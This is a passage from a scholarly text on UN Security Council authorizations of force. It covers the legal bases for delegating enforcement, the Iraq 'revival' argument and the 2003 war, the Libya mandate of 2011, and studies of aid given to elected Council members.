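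The charge does not fully fit the rest of the decade either. Somalia was not in an American sphere of influence, and Canada, Italy and Australia, which led or offered to lead later coalitions, were not permanent members. Like the great powers, Italy and Australia wanted to keep refugees or disorder from reaching them. Italy offered to lead the force in Albania as thousands of Albanians crossed the Adriatic. On the day the Council voted, an Italian warship collided with a boat full of Albanians, and more than 80 people drowned. Proximity may explain the pattern better than a pact among great powers.

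How long the troops stayed matters more than who asked for them. France left Rwanda after two months, and the American-led coalition in Haiti gave way to a UN force after six. The Council attached the fewest conditions to the Russian-led force in Abkhazia, and that arrangement most resembled a sphere of influence. The troops were still there when Russia and Georgia went to war in 2008. Russia then recognized Abkhazia as an independent state, and in 2009 it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission that had been monitoring the troops.

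### Whether the Council may lend its powers

These operations revived the argument over Resolution 678. Article 53 of the Charter provides for enforcement by regional organizations, but no article provides as directly for enforcement by coalitions. Lawyers have proposed four sources for the Council's power to authorize coalitions, and each would limit that power differently.

One proposed legal basis for authorization is Article 42 alone. The article provides for operations by the "forces of Members of the United Nations", which can mean national forces under national command. In *Authorization of the Use of Force by the United Nations* (2009), Vinuesa treats authorizations as a delegation of the Council's own powers under this article. Weston had objected in 1991 that the article depends on the Article 43 agreements, which were never made.

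In reply, supporters cite the International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion on peacekeeping. France, the Soviet Union and others had refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, partly because there were no Article 43 agreements. The Court said the Charter had not left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" without such agreements. It also held that these missions were not enforcement, so its remark supports coalitions only indirectly. Under a reading that Chesterman finds strong, the Council needs Article 43 agreements to compel states to fight but can accept volunteers without them.

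Article 48 provides that all members, or "some of them", shall take the action required to carry out the Council's decisions, as the Council determines. A few lawyers have read it as a power to pick states for a military task. Most have rejected this reading because the article concerns who carries out a decision, and the Council must find the power to make that decision elsewhere. The article also fits badly with coalitions, because it obliges states to act, while coalition members choose whether to take part.

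One possible legal basis for authorization is the theory of implied powers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN has the powers essential to its duties, even if the Charter does not mention them. If the Council must keep the peace and has no army, it may therefore have the power to authorize willing states to act. This theory covers every operation from Korea to East Timor, but it sets no clear limits, so the Council could delegate whatever it thought necessary on whatever terms.

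A minority view holds that authorized coalitions act in collective self-defence under Article 51, so Resolution 678 only added political support to a right that states already had. This is tenable for Korea and Kuwait, which had suffered armed attacks, but it cannot explain Somalia, Rwanda or Haiti, where no foreign state had attacked anyone. It would also leave the Council with less control, since a coalition that did not need the Council's permission to begin could claim the right to continue without it.

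Article 42, read in light of what the Council has done since 1950, is the most convincing of the four. It accounts for the operations in civil wars, and it ties each of them to the Council's own finding of a threat to the peace, which Vinuesa believes the Council cannot delegate. Such practice has changed the Charter's meaning before, as with peacekeeping. The result does have a drawback. Chesterman compares it with the League of Nations, whose Council could only advise on collective action while each government decided whether to take part. The Charter's drafters had meant to replace that system.

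### Conditions for a valid delegation

In his 1999 book on delegation by the UN, Danesh Sarooshi argued that the Security Council can delegate its enforcement powers but must keep authority over their use. For a delegation to be valid, he concluded, the Council must state the purpose with a minimum of clarity, supervise the operation in some way and require the states concerned to report. It also keeps the right to change the terms or withdraw the power. Niels Blokker, a Dutch lawyer who examined the same practice in 2000, likewise thought that the Council could authorize coalitions but had to keep overall authority and control over them. He assessed that control by how precisely a resolution defined the task, how long the authorization lasted and what reports it required, and found that the Council's more recent resolutions did better on these points than Resolution 678.

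Resolution 84 falls short on almost every condition. Only one of the two purposes set in Resolution 83, repelling the attack, was clear enough to check. Without Lie's committee, nobody supervised the American command, and the United States decided for itself which reports were appropriate. The United States could also have vetoed any attempt to withdraw the recommendation.

The Council only recommended action in Korea, so a defender could reply that it delegated nothing. Sarooshi, however, thought it had lent the Unified Command several powers, including the power to conclude a ceasefire, which made the command comparable to one of the Council's own subsidiary bodies. Boutros-Ghali denied this in his 1994 letter to North Korea. If Sarooshi is right, the Council delegated more power in 1950 than in 1990 and kept less control over it.

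Resolution 678 improved on Resolution 84 by requiring regular reports, although Malaysia, which voted in favour, told the Council that the resolution did not adequately provide for accountability. Freeing Kuwait was a clear purpose, but the second purpose was as vague as it had been in Korea. The resolution was no better than Resolution 84 on supervision or the right to revoke.

Judged strictly by these conditions, the first two large delegations were defective, but few governments and no court have concluded that the wars were illegal. Vinuesa points out that the Charter provides no regular judicial review of the Council's decisions, though he accepts that the International Court could in theory find an authorization void if a suitable case came before it. The conditions have mattered more as arguments for members to use when drafting the next resolution.

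Sarooshi also held that a state that joins an authorized operation must continue until the Council decides that the operation has achieved its aim. Chesterman calls this untenable because the Council has never written such a duty into a resolution. He thinks Sarooshi has borrowed it from sanctions, which states may not lift on their own. Canada's withdrawal from the Zaire operation supports Chesterman's view. Few states would also volunteer for a coalition they could not leave.

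### What became accepted

After about 1996 few scholars disputed that the Council could authorize coalitions. Urquhart, the former UN official, criticized Resolution 678 in 1991 but by 1999 called the Council's response to Iraq "exemplary and prompt". *The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* went further than most and argued that the Council's rules for these operations already ensured UN control and accountability. That was too generous, because coalitions reported after they had acted and only Haiti had an independent team of monitors. The encyclopedia entry *Collective Security*, in EPIL, now lists force authorized by the Council beside self-defence as an exception to the Charter's ban on the use of force.

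The conditions have not become binding in the same way. Marko Svicevic's book *The United Nations Security Council and the Authorisation of Force* (2025), which covers eighty years of resolutions, finds that the Council has consistently given explicit permission in advance. According to the publisher's summary, authorizing resolutions still have no prescribed format or mandatory content.

Perhaps the most careful statement of the conditions is *Authorization of the Use of Force by the United Nations* (2011), by the Institut de droit international, the private association of international lawyers for which Vinuesa had written his report. It affirms the Council's power to authorize states and regional organizations to use force, and to change or end an authorization afterwards. It says the Council "should specify the objectives, scope and modes of control", and that states should interpret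 these strictly. The word "should" leaves open what follows if the Council does not specify them.

Two articles of the Institut's text deal with governments that claim more permission than they received. Under one, nobody may invoke an earlier authorization beyond its "specific objectives, time and scope". Under the other, the Council's silence, or its failure to condemn a war, does not amount to authorization. This second issue had come up over Kosovo in March 1999, when the Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft condemning NATO's bombing, and some of NATO's defenders treated the result as a form of approval. The Institut's members could not agree on whether states may ever intervene without authorization to stop genocide, so the text leaves that question aside. The Institut adopted it on 9 September 2011, while NATO aircraft were bombing Libya under a resolution that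 Russia and China said the alliance had already exceeded.

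## Iraq and Libya, 1991–2011: mandates stretched beyond their purpose

Resolution 687 ended the Gulf War in April 1991, but the Council never repealed Resolution 678, which had authorized that war and had no end date. The United States and Britain argued that whenever Iraq broke the terms of the ceasefire badly enough, Resolution 678 applied again and they could attack without another vote. They used this claim, which lawyers call the revival argument, to justify attacks in 1993 and 1998 and the invasion of 2003.

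In 2011 the Council issued a new authorization for Libya with a clearer purpose, the protection of civilians. NATO governments used it in a campaign that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the Council members that objected could neither narrow the authorization nor end it.

### How an old permission comes back

In its full form the revival argument runs as follows:

1. In Resolution 678 the Council authorized states to use force to free Kuwait, to implement "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace and security in the area.
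2. In Resolution 687 it set the terms of a ceasefire, above all that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This suspended the authority to use force without ending it.
3. If Iraq commits a "material breach" of those terms, it destroys the basis of the ceasefire.
4. The suspension then lapses, and states may use force under Resolution 678 again.
5. In Resolution 1441, of November 2002, the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq did not take it, so the authority of 1990 revived.

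"Material breach" comes from the law of treaties, under which a serious violation by one party can entitle the others to suspend the agreement. Critics reply that the Council had imposed the ceasefire terms, so the ceasefire was not an ordinary treaty between Iraq and the United States, and the Council had to decide what followed from a breach.

The two sides also disagreed about which resolutions the phrase "subsequent relevant resolutions" in Resolution 678 covered. The American Justice Department counted Resolution 687 among the most significant of them and concluded that the two resolutions gave a "continuing authority to use force". Stahn (2003), in *Enforcement of the Collective Will After Iraq*, argued that the phrase covered only resolutions that existed when the Council adopted Resolution 678. His reading is more natural, because the American reading implies that the Council approved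 force in 1990 to carry out demands it had not yet written.

### The raids of 1993 and 1998

In January 1993 Iraq obstructed flights by UN weapons inspectors and sent men into the demilitarized zone on the Kuwaiti border to remove equipment. The Council's president issued statements on behalf of the members that called this a material breach and warned of serious consequences. American, British and French aircraft then bombed missile sites in southern Iraq. Boutros-Ghali told reporters that the three governments had a mandate under Resolution 678 and that the raid conformed to the Charter. The argument that an Iraqi breach revived the authorization to use force had its strongest support in this case, because the Council itself had declared the breach.

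Britain did not use the argument for everything it did over Iraq. Stahn records that it relied on "overwhelming humanitarian need" when it helped set up a no-fly zone in southern Iraq in 1992.

In early 1998 Iraq was keeping inspectors out of several sites, and American officials threatened a military campaign that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said would be no "pinprick". Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated an agreement in Baghdad. The Council endorsed it in Resolution 1154 and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it violated the agreement. Several members stressed that the resolution gave no state an automatic right to attack, and the Council reserved the decision on any further steps for itself.

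Iraq stopped cooperating again that autumn. In Resolution 1205 the Council condemned this as a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687, but it did not mention a material breach or threaten consequences. On 15 December the chief inspector, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. Council members were discussing his report the next day when the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The British government treated Resolution 1205 as enough to revive the 1990 authorization to use force. Russia and China protested, and the inspectors did not return for four years.

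### What the members thought they had agreed in 2002

By the autumn of 2002 every government on the Council knew how the United States and Britain might use a finding that Iraq was in breach. Lord Goldsmith, then Attorney General and the British government's chief legal adviser, later said that members wanted a "firebreak" in the new resolution because of what had happened after Resolution 1205. His evidence appears in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of Sir John Chilcot's 2016 Iraq Inquiry report.

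The Council adopted Resolution 1441 unanimously on 8 November 2002. It decided in paragraph 1 that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" and in paragraph 2 gave it a final opportunity to comply through new inspections. Under paragraph 4, false declarations and failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach, which inspectors or members would report to the Council "for assessment". Under paragraph 12, the Council would then meet to "consider" the situation. In paragraph 13, it recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

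France and Russia wanted the Council to "decide" what would happen after a further breach, but the United States refused. The final text therefore required a meeting but did not settle what would follow if it produced no decision. The United States read this omission as permission to proceed. Stahn objects that states cannot derive a right to use force from the Council's silence.

Members' statements after the vote did not remove the doubt. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", but added that it did not constrain any state from acting to enforce the Council's resolutions. Mexico and Ireland said that force would need a further decision. Syria said that nobody should read the text as authorizing any state to use force. China, France and Russia said in a joint statement that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force.

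Diplomats had deliberately left the resolution ambiguous. The Canadian lawyer Michael Byers saw some sense in this, as a sign that they recognized the limits of law and wished "to preserve the rules for better days". The ambiguity helped secure a unanimous vote and brought inspectors back to Iraq, but its serious drawback was that it let the United States claim the Council's authority for a war that most of the Council did not support.

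### The Attorney General's two statements

Goldsmith was pessimistic at first. Days after the vote he told the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, that the resolution seemed to leave it to the Council to decide whether Iraq was in material breach. In February 2003 American officials in Washington told him they would never have accepted a text that required a second resolution. He was impressed, but noted that he had little evidence, beyond a couple of telegrams, that France had understood the text the same way.

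On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion, the British Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, gave the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, a long secret opinion setting out the arguments on both sides. The British view had always been that only the Council could assess whether Iraq had broken the ceasefire, and the UN's legal counsel had taken the same position in 1992. The United States thought that a breach was an objective fact that any state could establish, but Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed. He noted that under the American reading the Council would have to meet, but states could go to war even if an overwhelming majority of its members spoke against it.

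He advised that a further resolution was the safest course. He accepted that "a reasonable case can be made" for revival without one, provided that there was hard evidence of Iraqi non-compliance, but warned that a court might well disagree. He also advised that Britain could not ignore a veto because it was "unreasonable", and that changing the Iraqi government could not be the aim of the war, although removing Saddam Hussein might be lawful if disarmament required it.

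Goldsmith's public statement of 17 March contained none of the doubts he had expressed ten days earlier. In a short written answer to a question in the House of Lords, he set out the steps from Resolution 678 to Resolution 1441, called it "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply, and concluded that the authority to use force "has revived and so continues today". The public could not compare the statement with his earlier opinion until April 2005, when The Guardian printed the opinion as *Full text: Iraq legal advice*.

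In between, the head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, and the government's senior civil service lawyer both asked for a clear answer on whether the war would be lawful. On 13 March Goldsmith decided that revival was, on balance, the "better view". The facts about Iraq had hardly changed in six days, but soldiers and officials could not easily act on advice that there was a serious possibility the war was illegal.

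Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she believed the invasion of Iraq would be unlawful. Bindman reports in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that publishing her resignation letter increased the pressure on the government to release Goldsmith's full advice.

### The second resolution

Britain, the United States and Spain tried to get the Council's approval anyway. Under their revised draft of 7 March, Iraq would have missed its final opportunity "unless, on or before 17 March 2003, the Council concludes" that it had cooperated fully. Inaction by the Council would therefore have favoured war. A finding in Iraq's favour would have needed nine votes and no veto, so either the United States or Britain could have blocked it alone.

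The draft needed nine votes, and the sponsors could count on four, their own three and Bulgaria's. They needed five of the six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote against the draft "whatever the circumstances". According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair and Straw concluded on 12 March that they had no chance of a majority. Without nine votes, the draft would have failed even if France had abstained. The sponsors' diplomats agreed to cast "heavy blame on the French", and on 17 March the sponsors announced that they would not seek a vote.

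The House of Commons approved the war the next day by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion began on 20 March. In an addendum to Kirgis's (2003) *Armed Force in Iraq*, Mary Ellen O'Connell describes the letters that Britain and the United States sent to the Council that day. Britain claimed a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions, and the United States argued that the basis of the 1991 ceasefire was gone. The White House listed 49 countries that supported the coalition. Argentina, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan and Sweden were among those that publicly opposed force without a second resolution. American inspectors later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, though the legal argument had also rested on Iraq's failure to cooperate.

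### What the Chilcot inquiry found

The inquiry examined how the government had reached its view that the war was legal, and Chilcot called the circumstances of that decision "far from satisfactory". The inquiry did not decide whether the war was legal, which he said only a properly constituted court could do.

The government had put off asking for Goldsmith's formal advice. His draft of January 2003 went to Blair but not to the Defence Secretary, and Straw did not read it for at least two weeks. On 14 March Goldsmith's office wrote that the legal case required strong evidence of further material breaches by Iraq, and that whether Iraq had committed them was "a judgment for the Prime Minister". Blair's private secretary replied the next day that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq had. The inquiry could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on, and neither letter mentioned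 the opinion of the UN inspectors, which Goldsmith had called highly significant a week before.

Blair told the Cabinet on 6 March that it was for the Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating, but nine days later he made that determination himself. Britain had always maintained that individual states could not do this, yet its own case ultimately depended on his determination.

When the Cabinet met on 17 March, it had Goldsmith's written answer but not his opinion of 7 March. Ministers who had read the earlier opinion did not ask why his view had changed. The inquiry concluded that the Cabinet had not been misled but should have known about the legal uncertainties. This process settled how one of the two main invading states interpreted a Council resolution, and nobody outside its government had the power to correct it.

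### The reverse veto and the rules meant to prevent it

In 1993 the American international lawyer David Caron coined the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to stop the Council from ending a measure it has already approved. Ending an open-ended authorization is a decision of substance, so any permanent member can block it. The same applied to sanctions. By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the embargo on Iraq, but the United States and Britain could maintain it by not agreeing. Caron proposed writing a special voting rule into such resolutions so that a veto could not stop the Council from ending them.

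The argument that an old authorization can revive adds to the power that permanent members have through the veto. In 2003 the United States could have vetoed any resolution that declared Resolution 678 exhausted, and it also claimed the right to judge for itself when Iraq's conduct had revived the authorization. A permanent member in that position needs the Council's agreement only once. The United States used the agreement of 1990 to justify a war twelve years later that the members of 1990 had never discussed.

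White (2004) argues in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* that a resolution expresses the will of the Council as a body, so members that interpret it afterwards must not substitute their own will. He writes that powerful states seek the Council's approval as a "golden fleece" because other governments generally accept what the Council has endorsed. He considers abuse by the permanent members a greater danger than abuse by the Council.

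After the crises of 1998, the American lawyers Lobel and Ratner argued in *Bypassing the Security Council* that the Council must authorize force explicitly, and that states may not infer permission from a condemnation or a warning. They proposed that states read an authorization narrowly where its purpose is ambiguous, and that the permission end with a permanent ceasefire unless the Council explicitly extends it. They also favoured giving authorizations expiry dates.

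Under these rules, Resolution 678 lapsed in April 1991, and neither Resolution 1205 nor Resolution 1441 could have replaced it. The drafting history supports this argument. In Resolution 686, the provisional ceasefire of March 1991, the Council stated that the authority to use force remained valid, but it included no such statement in Resolution 687 a month later. Boutros-Ghali's remarks in 1993 count against the argument, since he plainly thought the authority had survived the ceasefire.

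Goldsmith rejected the demand for explicit wording because, in his view, the Council had used "material breach" and "serious consequences" as accepted terms for reviving the authority to use force. A supporter of revival could add that a coalition has less reason to stop fighting if it needs a vote to resume. That worry is reasonable in the first weeks of a ceasefire but weak after twelve years.

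Lobel and Ratner applied their view to the coming war in October 2002 in *The United Nations Charter and the Use of Force Against Iraq*, written with Burroughs, Weiss and colleagues (2002). The paper stressed that the Charter is a treaty of the United States and so part of its supreme law. Of Lobel and Ratner's proposals, only the sunset clause works without the lead state's goodwill, because an expired authorization needs no interpretation. The United States accepted such a clause in June 2004, when it wanted the Council's support for the multinational force in occupied Iraq. In Resolution 1546, the Council tied the force's mandate to the end of Iraq's political transition and promised to end it earlier if the Iraqi government asked. The Council later renewed the mandate, which expired at the end of 2008.

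### Libya and Resolution 1973

In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and an armed uprising took control of eastern Libya. The Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and other sanctions, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone. By the middle of the month government troops were close to Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and Gaddafi promised to show its defenders no mercy.

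The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March with ten votes in favour. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution authorized states, acting nationally or through regional organizations, to take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", and excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". It also created the no-fly zone. States had to notify the Secretary-General of their measures immediately, and he had to report to the Council within seven days and then every month.

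Resolution 1973 met Blokker and Sarooshi's conditions on purpose and reporting for a valid delegation better than Resolution 678 had, but it had no end date. After the vote, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained how the no-fly zone would be enforced, what the rules of engagement would be or what limits there would be on force. Russia had submitted a draft demanding a ceasefire the day before the vote, but it did not use its veto, in part because the Arab League wanted action.

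According to *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic* (2019), Barack Obama had said as a candidate that a president could not order an attack alone unless the nation faced an actual or imminent threat. As president, he did not ask Congress to authorize the Libyan operation, and in justifying it he stressed the "historic resolution" that the United States had helped to pass. He used the Council resolution in place of a vote in Congress, whereas Bush had used one to win such a vote in 1991. In June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, but then also refused to restrict its funding.

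### From Benghazi to Tripoli

French aircraft destroyed government vehicles outside Benghazi on 19 March, and the immediate danger to the city passed. NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March under a Canadian general, Charles Bouchard. The United States handed most of the bombing to its allies but still supplied most of the refuelling and surveillance aircraft they needed to sustain the campaign. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Sweden took part alongside NATO members.

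In a joint article published on 14 April, Obama, British Prime Minister David Cameron and French President Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate did not include removing Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue operations as long as he was in power. France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains, Qatar sent arms and soldiers, and British and French advisers worked with rebel commanders.

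Other governments tried to stop or limit the operation. On 21 March the Council turned down a Libyan request for an emergency meeting. The African Union proposed a ceasefire followed by talks on a political transition. Gaddafi accepted the plan on 10 April, but the rebels rejected it the next day because it let him stay. In June African ministers went to New York to ask the Council for a pause in the fighting. None of these efforts led to a vote on ending the authorization, and France, Britain and the United States could each have vetoed any resolution to end it.

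Rebels took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy leaving Sirte, and rebels captured and killed Gaddafi, who had been travelling in it. A week later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2016, which ended the authorization at 11:59 p.m. on 31 October, although Libya's new leaders had asked NATO to stay until the end of the year. The Council could end the operation then because the states running it had finished.

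### The mandate in dispute

NATO's Secretary General, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, maintained that the alliance had acted within its mandate throughout. The resolution authorized the protection of civilians across Libya, and government forces kept shelling cities such as Misrata for weeks after the rescue of Benghazi. NATO therefore treated the headquarters and supply lines behind those attacks as lawful targets. Its members could also point out that the Council had banned only an occupation force, not all foreign soldiers. The Council had also authorized protective measures "notwithstanding" a paragraph of the arms embargo, which some governments took to permit arming the rebels.

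Russia and China replied that the Council had authorized the protection of civilians, but NATO had taken one side in a civil war. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, told the Council in May that no party should pursue regime change under the guise of protecting civilians. South Africa's complaint carried particular weight because it had voted for the resolution, which would have failed if South Africa and one other supporter had abstained. President Jacob Zuma told his parliament in June that others were abusing the resolution for regime change and political assassinations.

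The complaint is strongest for the last two months of the campaign. In Sirte, where many people still supported Gaddafi, it was the rebels who were besieging the city, and NATO did not bomb them to protect its inhabitants. In September 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons concluded that the coalition had secured Benghazi in less than 24 hours, and that by the summer of 2011 the limited intervention had drifted into "an opportunist policy of regime change".

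Russia and China share some of the responsibility for how the Libya mandate was used. They could have vetoed Resolution 1973 or demanded a three-month limit in return for abstaining, as Council members had got France to accept a two-month limit on its Rwanda mission in 1994. Russia cited Libya when it vetoed a draft resolution on Syria in October 2011.

### Brazil's proposal

Brazil had abstained on Resolution 1973 and wanted to prevent a repetition without giving up on protecting civilians. It built on the responsibility to protect, a principle world leaders endorsed in 2005. Under it, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and if a state manifestly fails to do so, other states may act through the Council. In September 2011 President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly that the world also needed "responsibility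 while protecting", and in November Brazil's ambassador circulated a paper explaining the idea.

Under Brazil's proposal, states would have to exhaust peaceful means before using force, and force would need authorization from the Council or, exceptionally, the General Assembly. The authorization would have to limit the operation's legal basis, methods and duration. The force would have to do less harm than it was meant to prevent. Brazil also asked for better Council procedures to monitor how states interpreted and carried out resolutions, and to hold those states to account.

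American and European governments objected mainly to the requirement that states exhaust peaceful means first, since Benghazi might have fallen while diplomats tried them all. They also feared that close monitoring would let opponents of an operation obstruct it from New York. Gareth Evans, the former Australian foreign minister who had helped develop the responsibility to protect, welcomed the proposal as a way to rebuild agreement between supporters and critics of the Libyan operation.

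Brazil held a discussion at the UN in February 2012 and softened its position, accepting that some emergencies could require force before diplomacy had run its full course. Its term on the Council had already expired, so it could not press for the monitoring procedure there. The Secretary-General used some of the proposal's language in a report that summer, but no government turned it into a draft resolution. Antonio Patriota, the foreign minister who had promoted the proposal, resigned in August 2013 over an unrelated dispute with Bolivia, and his successors did little to revive it.

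## What studies show about great-power influence on authorizations

Elected members of the Security Council serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately, so a permanent member that wants an elected government's support has to win it within those two years. Brazil, for example, was on the Council for the vote on the Libyan mandate but left when its term ended in December 2011. Economists have used these fixed terms to test whether the United States pays for votes, while political scientists have asked why the United States seeks Council votes at all when it has the strongest army.

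### Aid to countries that hold a seat

The economists Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that each developing country received while it sat on the Council with the aid that the same country received in other years. They had American economic and military aid for 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid for 1960 to 2001. In simplified form, their main equation is:

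ln(aid) = b × seat + country effect + year effect + controls

"Seat" equals 1 in the years when a country is a member and 0 otherwise. The country effect controls for whatever stays constant about a country, such as a long alliance with Washington, and the year effect controls for changes in the whole aid budget. The coefficient b measures the change in aid associated with the seat. For American aid, the estimate of b is 0.466, which means a rise of 59%, or about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. Its standard error is 0.239, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a rise of about 150%. UN aid rose by 8%, too little to distinguish from chance.

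If American aid was meant to buy votes, it should have gone to Security Council members when their votes mattered most. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of New York Times articles that mentioned both the UN and the Security Council. Members received no extra aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, but nearly 170% more in the third with the most. The second figure depends heavily on countries that normally got no American aid, because the estimate uses a logarithm, which turns a move from no aid to a little into an enormous increase. When Kuziemko and Werker dropped the country-years without aid, the increase in the years with the most articles was about 40% and still statistically significant, so that is the safer figure to quote.

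UN aid to Council members also rose in busy years, mainly through UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, which Americans had directed since 1947. UNICEF gave members about 63% more in those years. Aid from the other large UN agencies showed no clear pattern.

### Why rotating seats help

Kuziemko and Werker used the timing of American aid to argue against two explanations of why aid rises with a Council seat that involve no bargain over votes. A country that is becoming more important in the world might attract both, or a seat might draw donors' attention to its poverty. But aid was at its normal level in the year before a country won election. It rose in the election year, roughly doubled by the second year of the term, and then fell back to a level that the data could not distinguish from the starting point. A country whose importance had grown permanently would have kept the extra money,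 and donors would probably not have forgotten its needs within a year.

Elected members also cannot choose what happens during their term. Governments campaign for seats years ahead, so Angola and Cameroon did not know that their terms would coincide with the American push for war in Iraq. Members cannot be re-elected immediately, so they leave on a fixed date whatever their relations with Washington.

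The date when a member joins is less random. Uzonyi (2025), in *Regional Group Democracy and Election to the United Nations Security Council*, found that a state with more democratic institutions than its regional neighbours is more likely to be elected. That could distort the aid results if becoming more democratic won a country both a seat and more aid. However, Kuziemko and Werker controlled for a democracy score, and democratization would not explain why the aid stopped when the term ended. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) links election to giving aid, which matters less here because studies of vote-buying mostly cover countries that receive it.

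Scholars have found financial benefits to holding a Security Council seat, and Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, also associate a seat with more security and less conflict. A government may therefore value its seat for reasons unrelated to selling its vote.

### Loans and loyal voters

The United States also has the largest share of votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. In *Global horse trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) examined 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. They found that elected Council members were more likely than other countries to be in an IMF programme, and they found some evidence that the Fund attached fewer conditions to those members' loans.

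These studies compared members with non-members and did not look at how members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, used a record of every vote on 2,530 draft resolutions between 1946 and 2015. For each year, they separated elected members that agreed with the United States on every draft from those that disagreed at least once. The table converts their estimates into percentage changes from a country's usual level.

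| Source of money | All elected members | Always voted with the United States | Disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aid | +18% (weak evidence) | +42% | +1% (not significant) |
| IMF loans | +7% (not significant) | +51% | −20% (not significant) |
| World Bank loans | +30% | +51% | +16% (not significant) |

The gap between loyal and dissenting members was statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans.

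The United States seems to have rewarded different governments through different channels. Friendly countries that voted with it received more American aid, which Congress and the public were unlikely to oppose. Countries that had not been receiving American aid got no more of it when they voted with the United States, but their IMF loans were more than 200% larger and their World Bank loans more than 150% larger. Dreher and colleagues call this the "dirty-work" hypothesis, because the institutions make payments that would embarrass the American government if it made them directly. As a check, they looked at the Islamic Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, over which the United States has much less influence, and found that countries voting with it got nothing extra from either.

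This is the main re-test of vote-buying from the 2020s, and it supports the older results but narrows them to members that cooperate. Its data stop in 2015. Governments also choose how to vote, though not when their terms end, so a government might vote with Washington and receive more aid because relations had improved for some other reason. The researchers controlled for each country's General Assembly votes, which should capture much of this, but they accept that they cannot rule out other causes.

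### Why no single vote can be read as bought

Averages over hundreds of country-years do not show why one member voted as it did on a particular resolution, and nobody can observe how the same government would have voted without aid. Sponsors usually know each member's position before a vote and may withhold a draft they expect to lose, so the votes that would have shown resistance to pressure often never take place. Kuziemko and Werker concluded that aid flows were more trustworthy evidence than the voting record.

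The averages can also understate pressure. If the United States rewards some members and cuts off aid to others, as it did to Yemen, the two effects partly cancel out.

Even the best-known individual cases are uncertain. Press reports cited by Weston put the World Bank loan to China after Resolution 678 at $114 million, while a member of Congress quoted by Dreher and colleagues put it at $140 million and said the administration had unblocked it immediately after the vote. Dreher and colleagues' example of Guinea shows that a payment may secure little. World Bank money for Guinea rose by $145 million in 2001, when the country won its Council seat, and Guinea voted for Resolution 1441 the following year. In March 2003 it was still undecided about a second resolution.

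Theory also doesn't easily explain why anyone would pay for an elected member's vote. One standard index of voting power counts how often a member's vote turns a losing side into a winning one. By this index, each permanent member has 19.6% of the power in the Council and each elected member has less than 0.2%. The payments make more sense if the United States wants a large majority, and there is evidence that it has reason to.

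### Why a strong state asks

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, notes that governments since the Gulf War have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would hurt them, which legal and moral theories struggle to explain. In his account, other states want reassurance about where a superpower's war will lead more than they want a legal judgment on it. None of them can restrain a superpower alone. They would like to cooperate with it unless it goes too far, and then to resist together, so they need a common signal that it has gone too far. The Council's vote can serve as that signal because every government sees it and expects the others to take notice. A superpower that seeks approval, and changes its plans to get it, shows that it accepts a limit.

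*Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson 2006) puts more weight on what outsiders learn. It borrows its model from research on committees in the American Congress, which holds that a committee gives the full chamber more credible information when its members hold varied and representative views. By the same logic, approval by a Council of fifteen governments from different regions can reassure outsiders in a way that a coalition of like-minded allies cannot. Thompson argues that foreign leaders infer that the lead state's aims are limited, because a more ambitious state would not have accepted the drawbacks of going to the Council. Foreign publics, who know little about distant conflicts, use the Council's approval as a shortcut when they judge whether a war is justified. In a poll of January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians said that they would believe the UN over President George W. Bush if the two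 disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

Voeten and Thompson differ on what a refusal means. If Voeten is right, a failed resolution is a warning no matter who blocked it, because the Council's approval is useful as a line that everyone recognizes. If Thompson is right, the public should learn very little from a veto by a government that always objects. The Kosovo war fits Thompson's account better, because NATO's members stayed united even though Russia and China opposed the bombing.

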